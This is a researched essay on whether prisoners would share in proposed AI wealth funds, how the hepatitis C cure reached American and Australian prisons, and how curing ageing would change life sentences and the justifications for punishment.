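OpenAI proposed a similar fund in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026). The paper presents the company's ideas as a way to make advanced AI benefit everyone, but the fund would give a stake to "every citizen", according to a passage quoted in Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. Companies would donate shares to start the fund, perhaps 1 to 5 per cent of their stock, according to industry estimates in Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?* (2026).

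Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, published in June 2026, would make large AI companies hand over half their shares to a public fund, which could pay out 5 per cent of its value each year. His office estimated in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that this could give "everyone in America" more than $1,000 a year. Five per cent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, and paying $1,000 each to 340 million people would use up almost all of it, leaving little for the health care and housing also promised in the bill. The fund couldn't sell its shares, so the cash would have to come from company dividends, and Sanders admits that many AI firms don't yet make a profit.

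The bill calls for payments to "the American people" and lets Congress decide later how to make them. It also promises a decent standard of living to every man, woman and child in the United States, which seems to cover prisoners and most immigrants. But Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) describes the payments as dividends to taxpayers, and most prisoners earn too little to pay income tax. The bill is unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, although President Trump has also talked about making the public a partner in AI companies.

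Dario Amodei of Anthropic, quoted in the same article, expects that long-term income support may become necessary for "a significant fraction of the labor force". Official American statistics don't count prisoners in the labour force, though Amodei wasn't proposing a rule for who should qualify. A programme to replace lost wages could leave prisoners out because they had no proper wages to lose.

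The Windfall Trust, a group working out how a global fund might operate, has the widest ambition. Anna Yelizarova, one of its founding researchers, argues in *The Missing Institution* that every person has a legitimate claim to a share of the value AI creates. The Future of Life Institute describes the idea as a fund in which everyone born on Earth would have a share. That wording is the best for prisoners in any of the plans, because a conviction can't change where someone was born.

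Payments would start with the poorest communities, which could leave out poor prisoners. A penniless prisoner in Texas doesn't live in a poor community by world standards, and a house-to-house survey in Malawi would miss people in prison.

| Plan | Who benefits | Children | Non-citizens | Prisoners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause | Humanity broadly | Not mentioned | Included by implication | Not mentioned |
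| Altman's equity fund | Citizens over 18 | Excluded | Excluded | Not mentioned |
| Windfall Trust | Everyone, poorest first | Included by implication | Included by implication | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI's wealth fund | Every citizen | Included by implication | Excluded by implication | Not mentioned |
| Sanders's bill | "The American people" | Named | Unclear | Not mentioned |

Some of these planners also misdescribe the Alaska dividend, which they use as a model. Yelizarova writes that Alaska pays "every resident", and the summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* says the 2025 dividend went to "every Alaskan". They probably forgot about the excluded prisoners or never knew about them. But if people who want to include everyone can miss the exclusion in such a well-known program, they could easily copy it by accident. An AI that learned about Alaska from documents like these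 might also conclude that a payment to "every resident" can leave prisoners out.

### When the rule doesn't mention prisoners

In both Alaska and Washington, prisoners were paid at first because the rules were broad and didn't mention them. Legislators in one case and auditors in the other then noticed and pushed to exclude them, partly because of what such people look for. A payment to a murderer can embarrass an agency, and an auditor who checks for improper payments will find it, but nobody has the same reason to search for a prisoner who should have been paid and wasn't.

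Courts have ruled both for and against excluding prisoners, seemingly because the laws were worded differently. Alaska's legislature explicitly excluded prisoners, and the judges allowed it. In the CARES Act, Congress wrote "any individual" and listed a few exceptions, so Judge Hamilton could hold the IRS to that definition. A judge could do much less with the word "everyone" in a speech or mission statement, and none of the AI plans yet defines who is eligible as firmly as the CARES Act did. Sanders's bill would leave that definition to a later Congress.

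A sponsor who wants to include prisoners may do better to write "every living person" into the rule, with a complete list of exceptions, than to write "including people in prison." Naming prisoners would settle the question if the rule passed, but it would also invite a fight that they might lose, as they nearly did in the Senate. The broader wording is clear enough for a court to enforce without making prisoners the subject of the debate.

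Prisoners' risk of exclusion also depends on whether people receive payments or own capital. Epoch AI's *Controlling the capital after AGI* distinguishes a government-owned fund that pays dividends from a scheme that gives people capital of their own. A government that pays a yearly dividend decides each year who qualifies, so it could exclude prisoners in any year. If everyone received shares at the start, a later government would have to confiscate prisoners' shares to exclude them, and courts usually make that harder than changing an eligibility rule. People already in prison would have this protection only if they also received shares at the start.

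Yelizarova also describes how the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians shares its casino profits among its members and keeps children's money in trust until they grow up. A fund could hold money in trust for a prisoner who can't open a bank account, so that his share grew while he waited. A trust would help someone who will never be released only if he could spend the money in prison or give it to his family.

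All this assumes that a court can overrule whoever runs the payments. Scholl and Strawn had such a court, and they still needed lawyers and two and a half months to get the final order. A prisoner left out of a global fund would have nowhere to sue unless the fund's founders created a court like that.

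## How the hepatitis C cure reached prisons

Even a prisoner who received his full share of AI wealth couldn't buy a treatment his prison didn't allow. The hepatitis C cure, which went on sale in the United States in late 2013, is a good test of how quickly a medical breakthrough reaches prisoners.

Hepatitis C is a blood-borne virus that scars the liver. It usually spreads when people share needles to inject drugs. Doctors grade the scarring from F0 (none) to F4 (cirrhosis). According to the *Order Granting Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida, 2017), 20 to 50 per cent of people clear the virus within six months. Of the rest, about 30 per cent stay stable and 40 per cent get worse slowly, often taking more than 20 years to reach cirrhosis. The other 30 per cent get worse quickly, in some cases reaching cirrhosis within a year. Once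 the liver fails, half of patients live another five years.

The old treatment involved weekly injections for up to a year. It cured about 30 per cent of patients, and its side effects drove some to suicide. The new drugs, called direct-acting antivirals, are pills that cure about 95 per cent of patients in twelve weeks with very few side effects.

The first of these pills to sell widely, sofosbuvir, had a US list price of $84,000 for a twelve-week course. That was a particular problem for prisons. About 17 per cent of American prisoners had hepatitis C, compared with 1 per cent of people outside, according to Beckman, Bilinski and colleagues (2016) in *New Hepatitis C Drugs Are Very Costly*, mainly because 20 to 55 per cent of prisoners have injected drugs. At list price, curing everyone infected in a prison of 1,000 people would have cost about $14 million, against $840,000 in a town of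 the same size.

### Fewer than one in a hundred

Beckman and colleagues asked every state prison system how many people it was treating for hepatitis C at the start of 2015. The 41 states that provided figures had 106,266 prisoners known to be infected and were treating 949 of them, or 0.89 per cent. The share treated ranged from zero in four states to 5.9 per cent in New York.

A one-day count understates how many prisoners were treated over a year. If every course lasted twelve weeks, 949 patients at a time would mean about 4,100 a year, or just under 4 per cent of those known to have the virus. But the known cases left out many infected prisoners, because only 17 states tested people routinely.

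Curing all 106,266 prisoners at list price would have cost $8.9 billion. The states were spending at least $39.8 million a year on hepatitis C treatment, and at that rate curing everyone would have taken more than 200 years. Some states began to spend more, including New York, where prison spending rose from $9.4 million in 2014 to a projected $44 million in 2016, according to The Marshall Project's *Why Some Prisons Are Spending Millions on a Pricey New Drug* (2016).

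State prisons also paid higher prices than other public buyers. Michigan paid the full $84,000, and ten of the 18 states that reported a price for sofosbuvir got less than 10 per cent off, while federal prisons and the military got at least 24 per cent off. Gregg Gonsalves, one of the researchers, told the magazine Hep that state prisons have no automatic legal right to a discount and "don't have much bargaining power". Prisoners' weak position therefore raised the price of their medicine as well as making officials less willing to pay for it.

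### The right to medical care

Unlike free Americans, American prisoners have a constitutional right to medical care. It comes from *Estelle v. Gamble*, a 1976 Supreme Court case about a Texas prisoner who said he had hurt his back doing prison work. Justice Marshall wrote that prison staff violate the ban on cruel and unusual punishment if they show "deliberate indifference" to a prisoner's serious medical needs. He reasoned that a prisoner has nobody else to rely on for treatment, and that the pain of going without it serves no purpose as punishment.

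The Court thus required prisons to provide medical care, but it set a low standard for that care. Officials violate the Constitution only if they know of a serious risk and disregard it, so a careless doctor may commit malpractice without violating the Constitution. Gamble lost his claim against the prison doctor because medical staff had seen him 17 times in three months.

At first it was unclear whether this right covered an $84,000 cure. In Pew Charitable Trusts' *Should Prisoners Get Expensive Hepatitis C Drugs* (2014), Lara Strick, who advised Washington State's prisons on infectious disease, said she didn't know the right answer and didn't think anyone else did.

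### Thirteen patients in Florida

Florida had more than 98,000 prisoners in 2017. At least 7,000 had hepatitis C, and the state's expert thought the number was closer to 20,000. In almost four years, 13 prisoners had received the new drugs, including three who were suing the state.

Private contractors ran the prisons' medical care. The state paid for drugs on an approved list, and the contractors paid for any others. The new pills were not on the list when they came out, so the contractors would have had to pay for them. In 2014 a prison doctor, Scott Kennedy, chose twelve prisoners with advanced liver damage and prepared them for treatment, but none got the pills because there was no money.

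Officials knew prisoners were dying. One administrator drafted a request to the legislature for $6.5 million in 2015 and another for $29 million in 2016. Someone inside the prison department blocked both before they reached the legislature.

The state began treating Carl Hoffer, Ronald McPherson and Roland Molina only after they sued in May 2017. In November, Judge Mark Walker ruled that lack of money did not excuse the state from treating prisoners. He ordered treatment immediately for prisoners whose livers had failed, within six months for those with cirrhosis, and within about a year for those with moderate or severe scarring.

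Limited capacity was also an obstacle. Florida's expert, Daniel Dewsnup, testified that the prisons could probably evaluate only 100 patients a month. At that rate, evaluating 7,000 would take nearly six years. A single nurse was updating the spreadsheet that ranked patients by urgency. Walker told the state to increase its capacity.

Under the order, Florida screened 55,348 prisoners, diagnosed 7,185 and began treating 4,901, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Hoffer v. Inch*. The pills remove the virus but don't necessarily repair the liver scarring it causes. The order came too late for one of the three plaintiffs, whose liver had already failed and who died in early 2018.

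In 2019 Walker also ordered treatment within two years for prisoners with little or no scarring. Florida appealed and won. In *Carl Hoffer v. Secretary, Florida Department Corrections*, Judge Newsom (2020) held that the state could monitor these prisoners and give them the pills only if they developed moderate scarring, got worse quickly or had another condition such as HIV. The Constitution requires "minimally adequate" care, which he called "quite minimal". A prison may consider cost when it decides what care to offer, but a lack of money doesn't excuse it from providing the minimum.

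Newsom argued that ordinary Americans go without treatment every day because they can't afford it, and that it would be "topsy-turvy" to give prisoners more. That reasoning could help prisoners if treatment became nearly free, because people outside prison would no longer go without it and cost would no longer be a reason to refuse it. But he also said that monitoring an illness will often be enough even when a cure exists, so a prison might still withhold a free cure if its doctors sincerely thought a patient could wait.

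Dewsnup had testified that patients with early disease could wait, and that Florida usually saw them for only a few years. If they left before they got worse, somebody else would pay. He said "lifetime prisoners" were different because the state would have to treat them eventually, so waiting saves less money on them.

The two sides settled in August 2021, but some prisoners still rely on Walker's broader order. In 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida told one man that "Hoffer v. Inch is not law" and rejected his demand for immediate treatment.

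### A flat fee in Louisiana

The pills got cheaper as competitors appeared. By 2017, Florida put the price of a course of treatment at $25,000 to $37,000. Louisiana then stopped paying per patient.

The Associated Press (2019) reported that Louisiana was spending about $35 million a year on hepatitis C treatment and asked drug companies to offer unlimited pills for five years at no more than that. Asegua, a subsidiary of the drugmaker Gilead, won the contract. In Route Fifty's *How This State Is Using a 'Netflix Model' to Treat More People* (2019), the state's health secretary, Rebekah Gee, partly credited the deal to competition among at least three manufacturers.

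The deal covered state prisoners and people on Medicaid, the public insurance for those with low incomes. About 39,000 of them had the virus, and the state had treated roughly 1,100 of them the year before, according to KPEL's *Louisiana reaches Netflix model deal to tackle hepatitis C*. At $35 million a year, that was about $32,000 per patient treated. If the state met its target of 31,000 patients by the end of 2024, each cure would cost about $5,600. More importantly, the state would pay nothing extra for the drugs to treat one more patient.

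Louisiana also stopped requiring doctors to get approval before prescribing the pills. Its old rules had required patients to be sober, according to WRKF's *Has Louisiana Cracked Code Treating Hepatitis C*, so cheaper pills alone wouldn't have helped anyone who wasn't.

Treatment started in July 2019 and reached 2,290 people by late November. By June 2022 the total was above 11,000, according to the Louisiana Department of Health's *Over 11,000 Louisiana residents have accessed hepatitis C life-saving medication* (2022). That was well behind the pace needed to reach 31,000, but ten times the number treated in the year before the deal. The total includes both prisoners and Medicaid patients, so it doesn't show how many prisoners were cured.

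According to the Louisiana Department of Health, James LeBlanc, who ran the state's prisons, defended the deal by saying that it meant "releasing healthier individuals to the communities". That argument doesn't apply to prisoners who will die in prison, but the contract covered them too, and excluding them wouldn't have saved any money on drugs.

*Universal Opt-Out Hepatitis C Virus Testing and Treatment on Entry* followed people who entered California's prisons with hepatitis C and stayed at least six months. The share who started taking the curative pills within a year rose from 20 per cent in 2017–18 to 76 per cent in 2022–23, nine years after the pills went on sale.

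### Australia treated prisoners from the start

Australia began subsidising the pills for everyone in its public health system in March 2016, and more than 2,000 prisoners started treatment in the first year, about 6 per cent of all patients. Wilkinson and Griffin (2025), in *Australia's progress towards hepatitis C elimination*, report that the prison share of treatment courses rose to 25 per cent in 2019 and 41 per cent in 2024 (70 per cent in Queensland), when prisoners in 98 prisons started 3,425 courses.

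Only about 5 per cent of Australians with hepatitis C, roughly 3,100 people, are in prison on any given day, so the prisons start about one course of treatment a year for each infected person they hold. The American states in Beckman's survey provided at most one for every 26 infected prisoners.

Of the people treated for hepatitis C in 58 Australian prisons in 2024, 35 per cent had already been treated in prison in an earlier year, and many such patients have caught the virus again. But wide access to testing and treatment halved new infections in a five-year study of more than 3,600 prisoners, according to UNSW's *Hepatitis C in prisons*.

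Clean needles would help too, but Australian prisons don't hand them out. *The costs and benefits of a prison needle and syringe program* projects 2,932 new infections in prisons between 2025 and 2030 if that doesn't change. Australia will pay to cure the same prisoner repeatedly, even though clean needles might stop him catching the virus again. Needles are very cheap, so their price can't be the reason prisons don't provide them.

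Australia's programme covered everyone, so it reached prisoners without first having to win public sympathy for them. In the surveys that Wilkinson and Griffin cite, 63 per cent of the public and 53 per cent of health workers reported negative attitudes to people who inject drugs.

### Free people go without as well

More than 11,000 Americans died of hepatitis C in 2023, a decade after the cure went on sale. Fewer than a quarter of infected Medicaid patients received treatment within six months, according to the US health department's inspector general (*Less Than 25 Percent of Medicaid Beneficiaries With Hepatitis C Received Treatment*, 2026). States have kept removing restrictions on treatment, but many people still don't get treated, according to Stateline (*More states nix barriers to hepatitis C cure*, November 2026).

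Someone who enters a California prison with hepatitis C and stays for a year may now have a better chance of prompt treatment than a poor patient outside. The figures aren't strictly comparable, but prisons have the advantage that they can test everyone who arrives, and their patients don't miss appointments because they have moved. Other American prisons and jails lag behind California's. *Advancing Hepatitis C Elimination through Opt-Out Universal Screening and Treatment*, a 2024 review, found that financial and other barriers still limited treatment there.

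Preventing hepatitis C may be getting harder. Roll Call's *Syringe services in limbo under Trump, risking hepatitis C progress* (2026) reports that new federal policies bar funding that supports clean-needle programmes. In IDSA Reporter's *Hepatitis C elimination a 'political commitment challenge'* (2026), specialists describe eliminating the disease as a test of political commitment.

### What nearly free medicine would change

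Hepatitis C drugs were expensive mainly because a few companies controlled them. Asegua is unlikely to have promised Louisiana unlimited pills for a fixed fee if each extra course had been expensive to make. A superintelligence might invent cures and manufacture them for almost nothing, but whoever owned those cures could likewise charge a high price. Prisoners would benefit from the low production costs only if there were competition, a public owner or a contract like Louisiana's.

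If the price did fall, most of the budget problem would disappear. Prisons had little financial reason to cure people, because they paid for the pills while much of the savings went to whoever paid for patients' care after release. A free cure would remove that disincentive. AI could also do much of the testing and record-keeping that overwhelmed Florida's staff.

Better medicine could solve the problem of short stays. Of the infected Californians who didn't start treatment within a year, 46 per cent had left prison between six and twelve months after arriving. Researchers are studying a possible single-injection treatment, so prisons would no longer need to hold someone for twelve weeks to treat them. Long-term prisoners never had this difficulty, though 44 states considered how much of a sentence remained when deciding whom to treat. Beckman and colleagues didn't ask whether a long sentence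 raised or lowered a patient's priority.

Even if medicine were cheap, prisoners would still be a low priority and lack a political voice. The officials who blocked Florida's budget requests faced no voters in the prisons. A prison can fail to test for the disease or to order a free drug. Walker had to order Florida not to refuse treatment because of a prisoner's disciplinary record, and a prison could impose that condition however cheap the drug became. Cheap medicine does make such refusals harder to defend, because officials can no longer say they are saving money.

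Hepatitis C was 17 times as common in prison as outside, so prisons faced an unusually large bill for treating it. A treatment that everyone needed would cost about the same per person in prison as outside, so hepatitis C may be too pessimistic a guide to what prisons would have to spend on future treatments.

In other respects, the hepatitis C case is too hopeful a guide. It happened in rich countries with working courts, and most of the world's prisoners live elsewhere. The right in *Estelle* covers serious medical needs, so it would probably not extend to greater mental ability. Curing hepatitis C in prison also protects people outside, as experts on both sides of the Florida case agreed, because most prisoners eventually go home and can pass on the virus. Ageing isn't contagious, so the public would not have that reason to pay for treating it in prisoners.

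## Life sentences when ageing can be cured

Gregory Gadlin began a 967-year sentence in the United States in 2013, for sixteen counts of robbery and for having a weapon despite an earlier felony conviction. He is due for release in 2980. The judge must have expected him to die in prison, but if ageing can be cured, Gadlin could live to serve the full term.

*Once we cure aging, what happens to prisoners serving life sentences?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, poses a dilemma. If a prison gives life prisoners a cure for ageing, they may spend centuries in a cell. If it refuses, they die at about 70 while people outside live past 700, which the post describes as effectively murdering them.

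Letting each prisoner decide could soften the dilemma. Patients can usually refuse treatment, so offering a cure wouldn't force anyone to live for centuries behind bars. Most prisoners would probably accept it. The philosopher Rebecca Roache observes in her 2014 blog post *The future of punishment* that many Americans on death row ask courts for life imprisonment instead. If they are typical, prisoners would think withholding the cure was the worse option. But a choice between an early death and endless imprisonment is not much of a benefit, and both options are so bad because of the life sentence.

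American prisons have to treat serious medical needs, but some officials might deny that a cure for ageing is medicine. The bioethicist Leon Kass has argued that life extension is an enhancement, because it changes how a normal body works. Gizmodo's *What will jail terms be like when humans can live for centuries?* replies that cholesterol drugs and organ surgery also prolong life, and people consider them ordinary health care. Once most people outside prison had the cure, a prison doctor would find it hard to explain why prisoners' ageing didn't need treatment too.

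Several readers of the LessWrong post thought Gadlin's release date was irrelevant. One pointed out that no government has ever lasted long enough to keep somebody in prison for 967 years. Another said that prisoners often get parole. The post's author replied that a court can set the first parole date beyond a natural lifespan.

Change doesn't always favour prisoners. According to *Civil Death Penalty* (2026), only seven American states allowed life without parole before 1972, and others began to adopt the sentence when the Supreme Court struck down the existing death penalty laws that year. A superintelligence might also make institutions last much longer. Wars, bankruptcies and changes of government have closed prisons in the past, but a prison run by an AI could avoid them all and follow its original instructions for a thousand years.

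### Two sentences that used to be the same

A man of 25 who gets 60 years will probably die in prison, just like a man of 25 who gets life. *Punishment and Transformation* (2018) makes this comparison and puts life expectancy at 64 for people in prison, against 78.8 for Americans in general.

A cure for ageing would make the two men's punishments, which had been the same in practice, very different. If both could live to 1,000, the first would serve at most 60 years and leave prison at 85 in good health, while the second would serve 975 years, more than sixteen times as long. Americans serving virtual life, meaning 50 years or more, could therefore hope to outlive their sentences, but the larger number serving life without parole could not.

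Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford, noticed a similar problem in 2013 in the comments on Roache's post *Enhanced punishment*. If life extension became common, he wrote, very long sentences would become harsher than the judge intended. A retributivist could answer that a prisoner sentenced to a thousand years should serve them all, and that until now prisoners have avoided most of such a sentence by dying. But Sandberg doubted that any court could match a sentence to a crime so exactly. If a legal system accepts that a prisoner will die with 970 years of his sentence unserved, it can hardly insist that he serve all of those years if he lives.

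### Making sentences longer to match

Some lawyers have drawn the opposite conclusion. In *Immortality and Sentencing Law* (Haigh and Bagaric, 2002), Richard Haigh and Mirko Bagaric argue that sentencing will have to change as people live longer. Prison takes away time, and they think that when people have more time, a court must take more of it to punish them equally. In the example that Gizmodo quotes, a crime that earns 10 years when people live to 80 should earn 15 when they live to 120. If *s* is today's sentence, *L* is today's life expectancy and *M* is the new one, the new sentence is

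*s* × *M* / *L*.

For people who live to 1,000, the 10-year sentence becomes 125 years. At today's federal cost per prisoner, that would come to $5.5 million.

Gizmodo objects that nobody could know how long a particular person would live, and that 8,000 years in prison would be excessively cruel even for someone who lived to 10,000. The rule also measures a sentence only as a share of a life. Someone locked up for 125 years still has to live through every day of it, and his parents and children may not wait for him. The legal philosopher Douglas Husak suspects that there may be no single scale for severity, so that one punishment can be worse than another in one way and milder in another. If he is right, judges cannot use a formula to work out how much time to add to a sentence.

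Applied consistently, a rule that lengthened sentences in proportion to lifespan would help many people serving life, because it would give them a release date. A man sentenced to life at 30 who expected to die at 80 was losing five-eighths of his life. If he could live to 1,000, the same share would be 625 years, which is appalling, but he would eventually be released.

Alstott, Gluck and Rusyn (2025), in *Aging Out of Criminal Justice*, consider a more modest future in which Americans live to 100. They note that life sentences get harsher as lives get longer. They hope legislators will respond by shortening sentences, but fear that a ten-year sentence will come to seem light.

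### What prison would still be for

Prison is usually meant to give wrongdoers what they deserve (retribution), deter others from crime, protect the public from dangerous people, and reform offenders. A superintelligence that could prevent crime and treat the causes of violence would make some of these aims much less important.

Protecting the public would be the first reason for life sentences to disappear. If an AI could stop every assault before it happened, a murderer would be no more dangerous in a town than in a cell. Until then, a cure for ageing might make releasing prisoners riskier. Alstott and colleagues report that prisoners over 55 have the lowest rates of rearrest after release. If that is because they have grown wiser, they will still be safe to release with younger bodies, but if it is because they are tired and frail, a cure might make some of them dangerous again.

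Deterrence matters only while people can still commit crimes. During that period, the prospect of missing centuries of life might frighten a potential murderer more than prison does, but it can't deter past murders. The evidence for long sentences is also weaker than many voters assume. According to Alstott and colleagues, criminologists now think the growth of imprisonment had no statistically significant effect on violent crime in the 1990s and 2000s.

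Longer lives would give prisons more time to reform people. Roache (2014) suggests in *More cyborg justice* that centuries might be enough to reform even an 80-year-old psychopathic serial killer, though she asks whether it would be fair to hold him that long on the slight chance that he would reform. If a superintelligence could treat him in a month, prisons would not need to hold him for centuries to reform him.

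Retribution would remain a reason to punish people after all these changes, because no invention alters what somebody did. A reader of the LessWrong post also defended it on practical grounds, arguing that the justice system has to satisfy victims' desire for revenge, or they will take revenge themselves. Roache makes a similar point about vigilantes in The Next Web's *Life-extending tech will force us to rethink punishment* (2018). But an AI that could prevent murders could also prevent vigilante killings.

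Another reader, commenting on Roache's 2014 post, cited the sociologist Émile Durkheim, who thought punishment held a society together by showing what it would not accept. A public trial and conviction might do that without imprisoning anyone for centuries. The main argument for keeping someone in prison after the singularity would therefore be that they deserved it.

### Roache's harsher punishments

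Roache wrote her 2013 post on the day a court sentenced the mother and stepfather of Daniel Pelka, a four-year-old boy whom they had starved, tortured and killed. They had to serve at least 30 years, which she called "almost laughably inadequate". She assumed for the sake of argument that retribution was appropriate, and asked how technology might make their punishment more severe without making it inhumane.

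Roache described four possibilities. The state could extend prisoners' lives so that a life sentence lasted for centuries. It could copy a prisoner's mind onto a computer and run it a million times faster, so he would experience a thousand years in less than nine hours. It could use drugs or prison design to make time seem to pass more slowly. And it could replace guards with robots, because human guards have an interest in keeping prisoners reasonably content.

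Newspapers reported that Roache wanted to do these things, and some called her a scientist who was developing them. In 2014 she wrote that she endorsed none of the methods and was not a pure retributivist. When a reader said her first post had seemed to support harsher punishment, she accepted the criticism and said the post was much more emotional than her usual writing. She does think it matters what offenders deserve. She was also pointing out a real difficulty for retributivists, who want punishment to match the crime but mostly accept that the state must not torture a torturer.

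The best reply came from David Wallace, who commented on the 2013 post that whips, racks and starvation diets can already make prisoners suffer more, without new technology. He argued that Britain doesn't use them, on the principle that a state shouldn't inflict that much suffering on anyone, whatever they did, and so it has already given up the idea that a punishment must hurt as much as the crime. Roache answered that there might still be punishments harsher than today's sentences but short of torture, and that technology could help to explore them.

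A commenter called Owen doubted that extra life would be a punishment, since most people serving life evidently prefer it to death. *And Now For Something Reprehensible* (2013), published on Fight Aging!, a website that campaigns for longer lives, warned that governments soon use methods meant for the worst offenders on anyone too weak to avoid them.

Of the four, robot guards seem the most likely, and they could make prison crueller without anyone intending it. Wallace noted that human guards have often been very cruel, so replacing them might help. But a human guard can also smuggle out a complaint, refuse an order or feel sorry for someone, and a prison without staff would have fewer witnesses. Roache later worried that prisons could also become harsher by accident. As more of life moves online, she told The Next Web, a prison that keeps its old rules cuts people off from more of it.

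### What a murderer can forfeit

The retributivist case for leaving murderers behind might survive long reflection because it doesn't depend on hatred. Suppose a man killed a woman of 30 in 2024. She expected to live about another 50 years, but if the singularity comes within that time, she lost centuries of healthy life and everything she might have done with them. If her killer lives to 1,000, he gets what he took from her, and only because he happened to be alive at the right time. On this view, society wouldn't be treating him unfairly if it refused to cure his ageing.

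In *Effects of Indefinite Life on Criminal Punishment*, Stolyarov adds that people would see murder as a worse crime once it cut short a potentially unlimited life. A reader of the LessWrong post likewise thought ten years in prison would be far too short a sentence for murder.

Even if this argument succeeds, it applies to a minority of life prisoners. Bagaric, who wanted sentences to grow with lifespans, later argued with Jennifer Svilar that only first-degree murder deserves a permanent loss of liberty. They calculate that their rule would cut the number of Americans serving life by more than 60 per cent. The rule would not justify keeping Gadlin, a robber, in prison until 2980.

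A life sentence also differs from a death sentence because it takes away a murderer's liberty for ever but doesn't order his death. A retributivist might answer that letting him die of old age isn't killing him, and that everyone expected it when the judge sentenced him. But there was no cure for ageing then. If the prison now has one that would save him, and he can't get it anywhere else, refusing it comes very close to executing him without a court order.

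Retributivists, like luck egalitarians, care about what a murderer could foresee. Someone who killed a 40-year-old in 1995 could foresee taking about 40 years of life, but not a thousand. The case against someone who kills after the cure arrives is much stronger. If nobody died of old age but accidents killed one person in 2,000 each year, people would live for another 2,000 years on average, so the murderer would knowingly take about as much life as he had left himself.

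For a crime committed before the cure for ageing existed, an exclusion that matched the victim's loss might last 40 years. But a prisoner of 60 who had to wait 40 years for the cure would almost certainly die first, so his temporary exclusion would become permanent. To be consistent, a retributivist who thinks he should miss the benefits only for a term has to support giving him the cure at the start of that term. The state could still withhold freedom, money and greater mental ability, since he could receive those later.

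Very few crimes seem bad enough for an eternal sentence. In an interview quoted in Gawker's *In the Future, Jail Will Be Eternal Life in an "Artificial Hell"*, Roache considered giving Hitler a life sentence for every person killed in the Second World War. With 60 million deaths and 30 years for each, he would serve 1.8 billion years, which is still finite. She thought an eternal sentence might suit someone who deliberately tried to destroy the planet and all future generations.

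Bagaric's work also suggests that murder doesn't always deserve permanent imprisonment. In *Submission No. 2* to an inquiry by the parliament of Australia's Northern Territory, Bagaric (2026) uses the principle of proportionality to defend minimum terms of 25 or 30 years before a murderer can get parole. Those terms are long, but they would be a small part of a 1,000-year life.

### Prison as quarantine

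The philosophers Derk Pereboom and Gregg Caruso think nobody deserves to suffer for a crime. People don't choose their genes or their upbringing, and on this view they lack the kind of free will needed to deserve punishment. Pereboom and Caruso would still let a state confine dangerous people, for the same reason it may quarantine a blameless person with a deadly infection. But they think the state should restrict dangerous people no more than safety requires, make their lives as good as it can and treat whatever makes them dangerous. It should also deal with causes of crime such as poverty and abuse.

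The neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky urges a similar approach in his book *Determined*. The LessWrong post repeats two of his examples: people used to blame epileptics for their seizures and think children with dyslexia were lazy. Sapolsky hopes people will one day think of violence the way they now think of these conditions.

Prisoners would do better under this theory than under any other theory of punishment. They would get the cure for ageing, a share of the wealth and any improvement to their minds that didn't make them more dangerous. They could also leave as soon as releasing them was safe, so every prison would close if a superintelligence could make everyone safe.

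The philosopher Saul Smilansky objects that if prisoners don't deserve to be confined, the state owes them compensation. It would have to turn prisons into something like luxury hotels, a policy he calls "funishment", and then nobody would be afraid of going there. The objection is serious today, but it would matter much less in a society that could easily afford the hotels and no longer needed threats to prevent crime.

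Roache's objection would get stronger as AI improved. She asks why a state should wait for a crime if only prevention matters. One well-known study linked antisocial behaviour to a combination of childhood abuse and a particular gene. Considering what people deserve also protects innocent people, since a state that didn't could lock up abused children with that gene for life. Roache finds this abhorrent because the children have done nothing to deserve it.

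Defenders of quarantine can reply that predictions are too poor to justify locking up a child who is expected to kill. Suppose that one child in 10,000 will grow up to kill someone, and that a test is right 99 per cent of the time. Among 10,000 children, it will identify about 101 as future killers, and about 100 of them will be harmless. But a superintelligence might have a much better test. The defenders would then have to rely on their rule of restricting people as little as possible, and help the child instead of locking him up.

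That reply works for children who accept help, but an adult who refuses treatment and stays dangerous could be held in comfortable quarantine for centuries for a crime that deserved five years. It would be safer to use both ideas, so that what someone deserves limits how long the state may hold him, and the quarantine model requires his release sooner if he is safe.

### Is the man of 940 the man who did it?

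Joe Ligon went to prison at fifteen, after a drunken night in Philadelphia when others in his group stabbed two men to death. As Alstott and colleagues tell it, he came out 68 years later as an old man who had little in common with the boy imprisoned when Eisenhower was president.

With life extension, someone who commits a crime at 40 could still be in prison at 940. Roache suggests in the Gawker extracts that the prisoner might, strictly speaking, be a different person by then, in which case the state would be punishing him for someone else's crime. An article from the Prindle Institute, an ethics centre in Indiana, makes a similar argument about very old prisoners. It cites the philosopher Bernard Williams, who thought that an immortal person would either become terribly bored or change into someone else.

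The philosopher Derek Parfit thought that a criminal may deserve less punishment as the memories, beliefs and character traits connecting him with his earlier self weaken. Suppose that a prisoner loses a tenth of his remaining connections every ten years. After 50 years he still has 59 per cent of them, so he is mostly the same man. After 900 years he has less than one part in 10,000. On these invented figures, the argument is weak for someone serving 30 years but makes a 900-year sentence very hard to defend.

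But there are good objections. Most people think a man keeps his house and his children however much his character changes, so it seems too convenient if he loses only his guilt. A treatment that improved his memory might also keep him closely connected with the killer he used to be. And if the man of 940 is someone else, the cure for ageing gave the original prisoner far less than 900 extra years, which makes it less important to him.

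These objections don't apply to another argument in the same Prindle Institute article, which suggests that blame is useful partly because it encourages people to change, and that this works only while the crime is still an important part of their life story. Blaming a prisoner at 940 may therefore serve no purpose, even if they are still the same person.

### Release in exchange for a changed mind

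The LessWrong post proposes that governments offer to release life prisoners who take a drug to control their violent impulses, once doctors are confident that they are safe. A prisoner who refused might stay in prison for thousands of years.

Some countries and American states already make similar offers to sex offenders, who can take drugs that lower their testosterone. The sociologist James Hughes told Gizmodo that he didn't understand why some civil rights advocates objected even to the offer. He was more worried that states would make brain treatment compulsory to save money, or use it on dissidents, as the Soviet Union did with psychiatry.

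A man who had spent more than fifteen years in state custody agreed to experimental brain surgery for aggression. In 1973, a Michigan court ruled in *Kaimowitz v. Department of Mental Health* that his consent couldn't be valid, because the operation was dangerous and unproven and he might have felt that his release depended on it. The judges left open whether someone in his position could consent to a safe, established treatment, which a superintelligence might offer.

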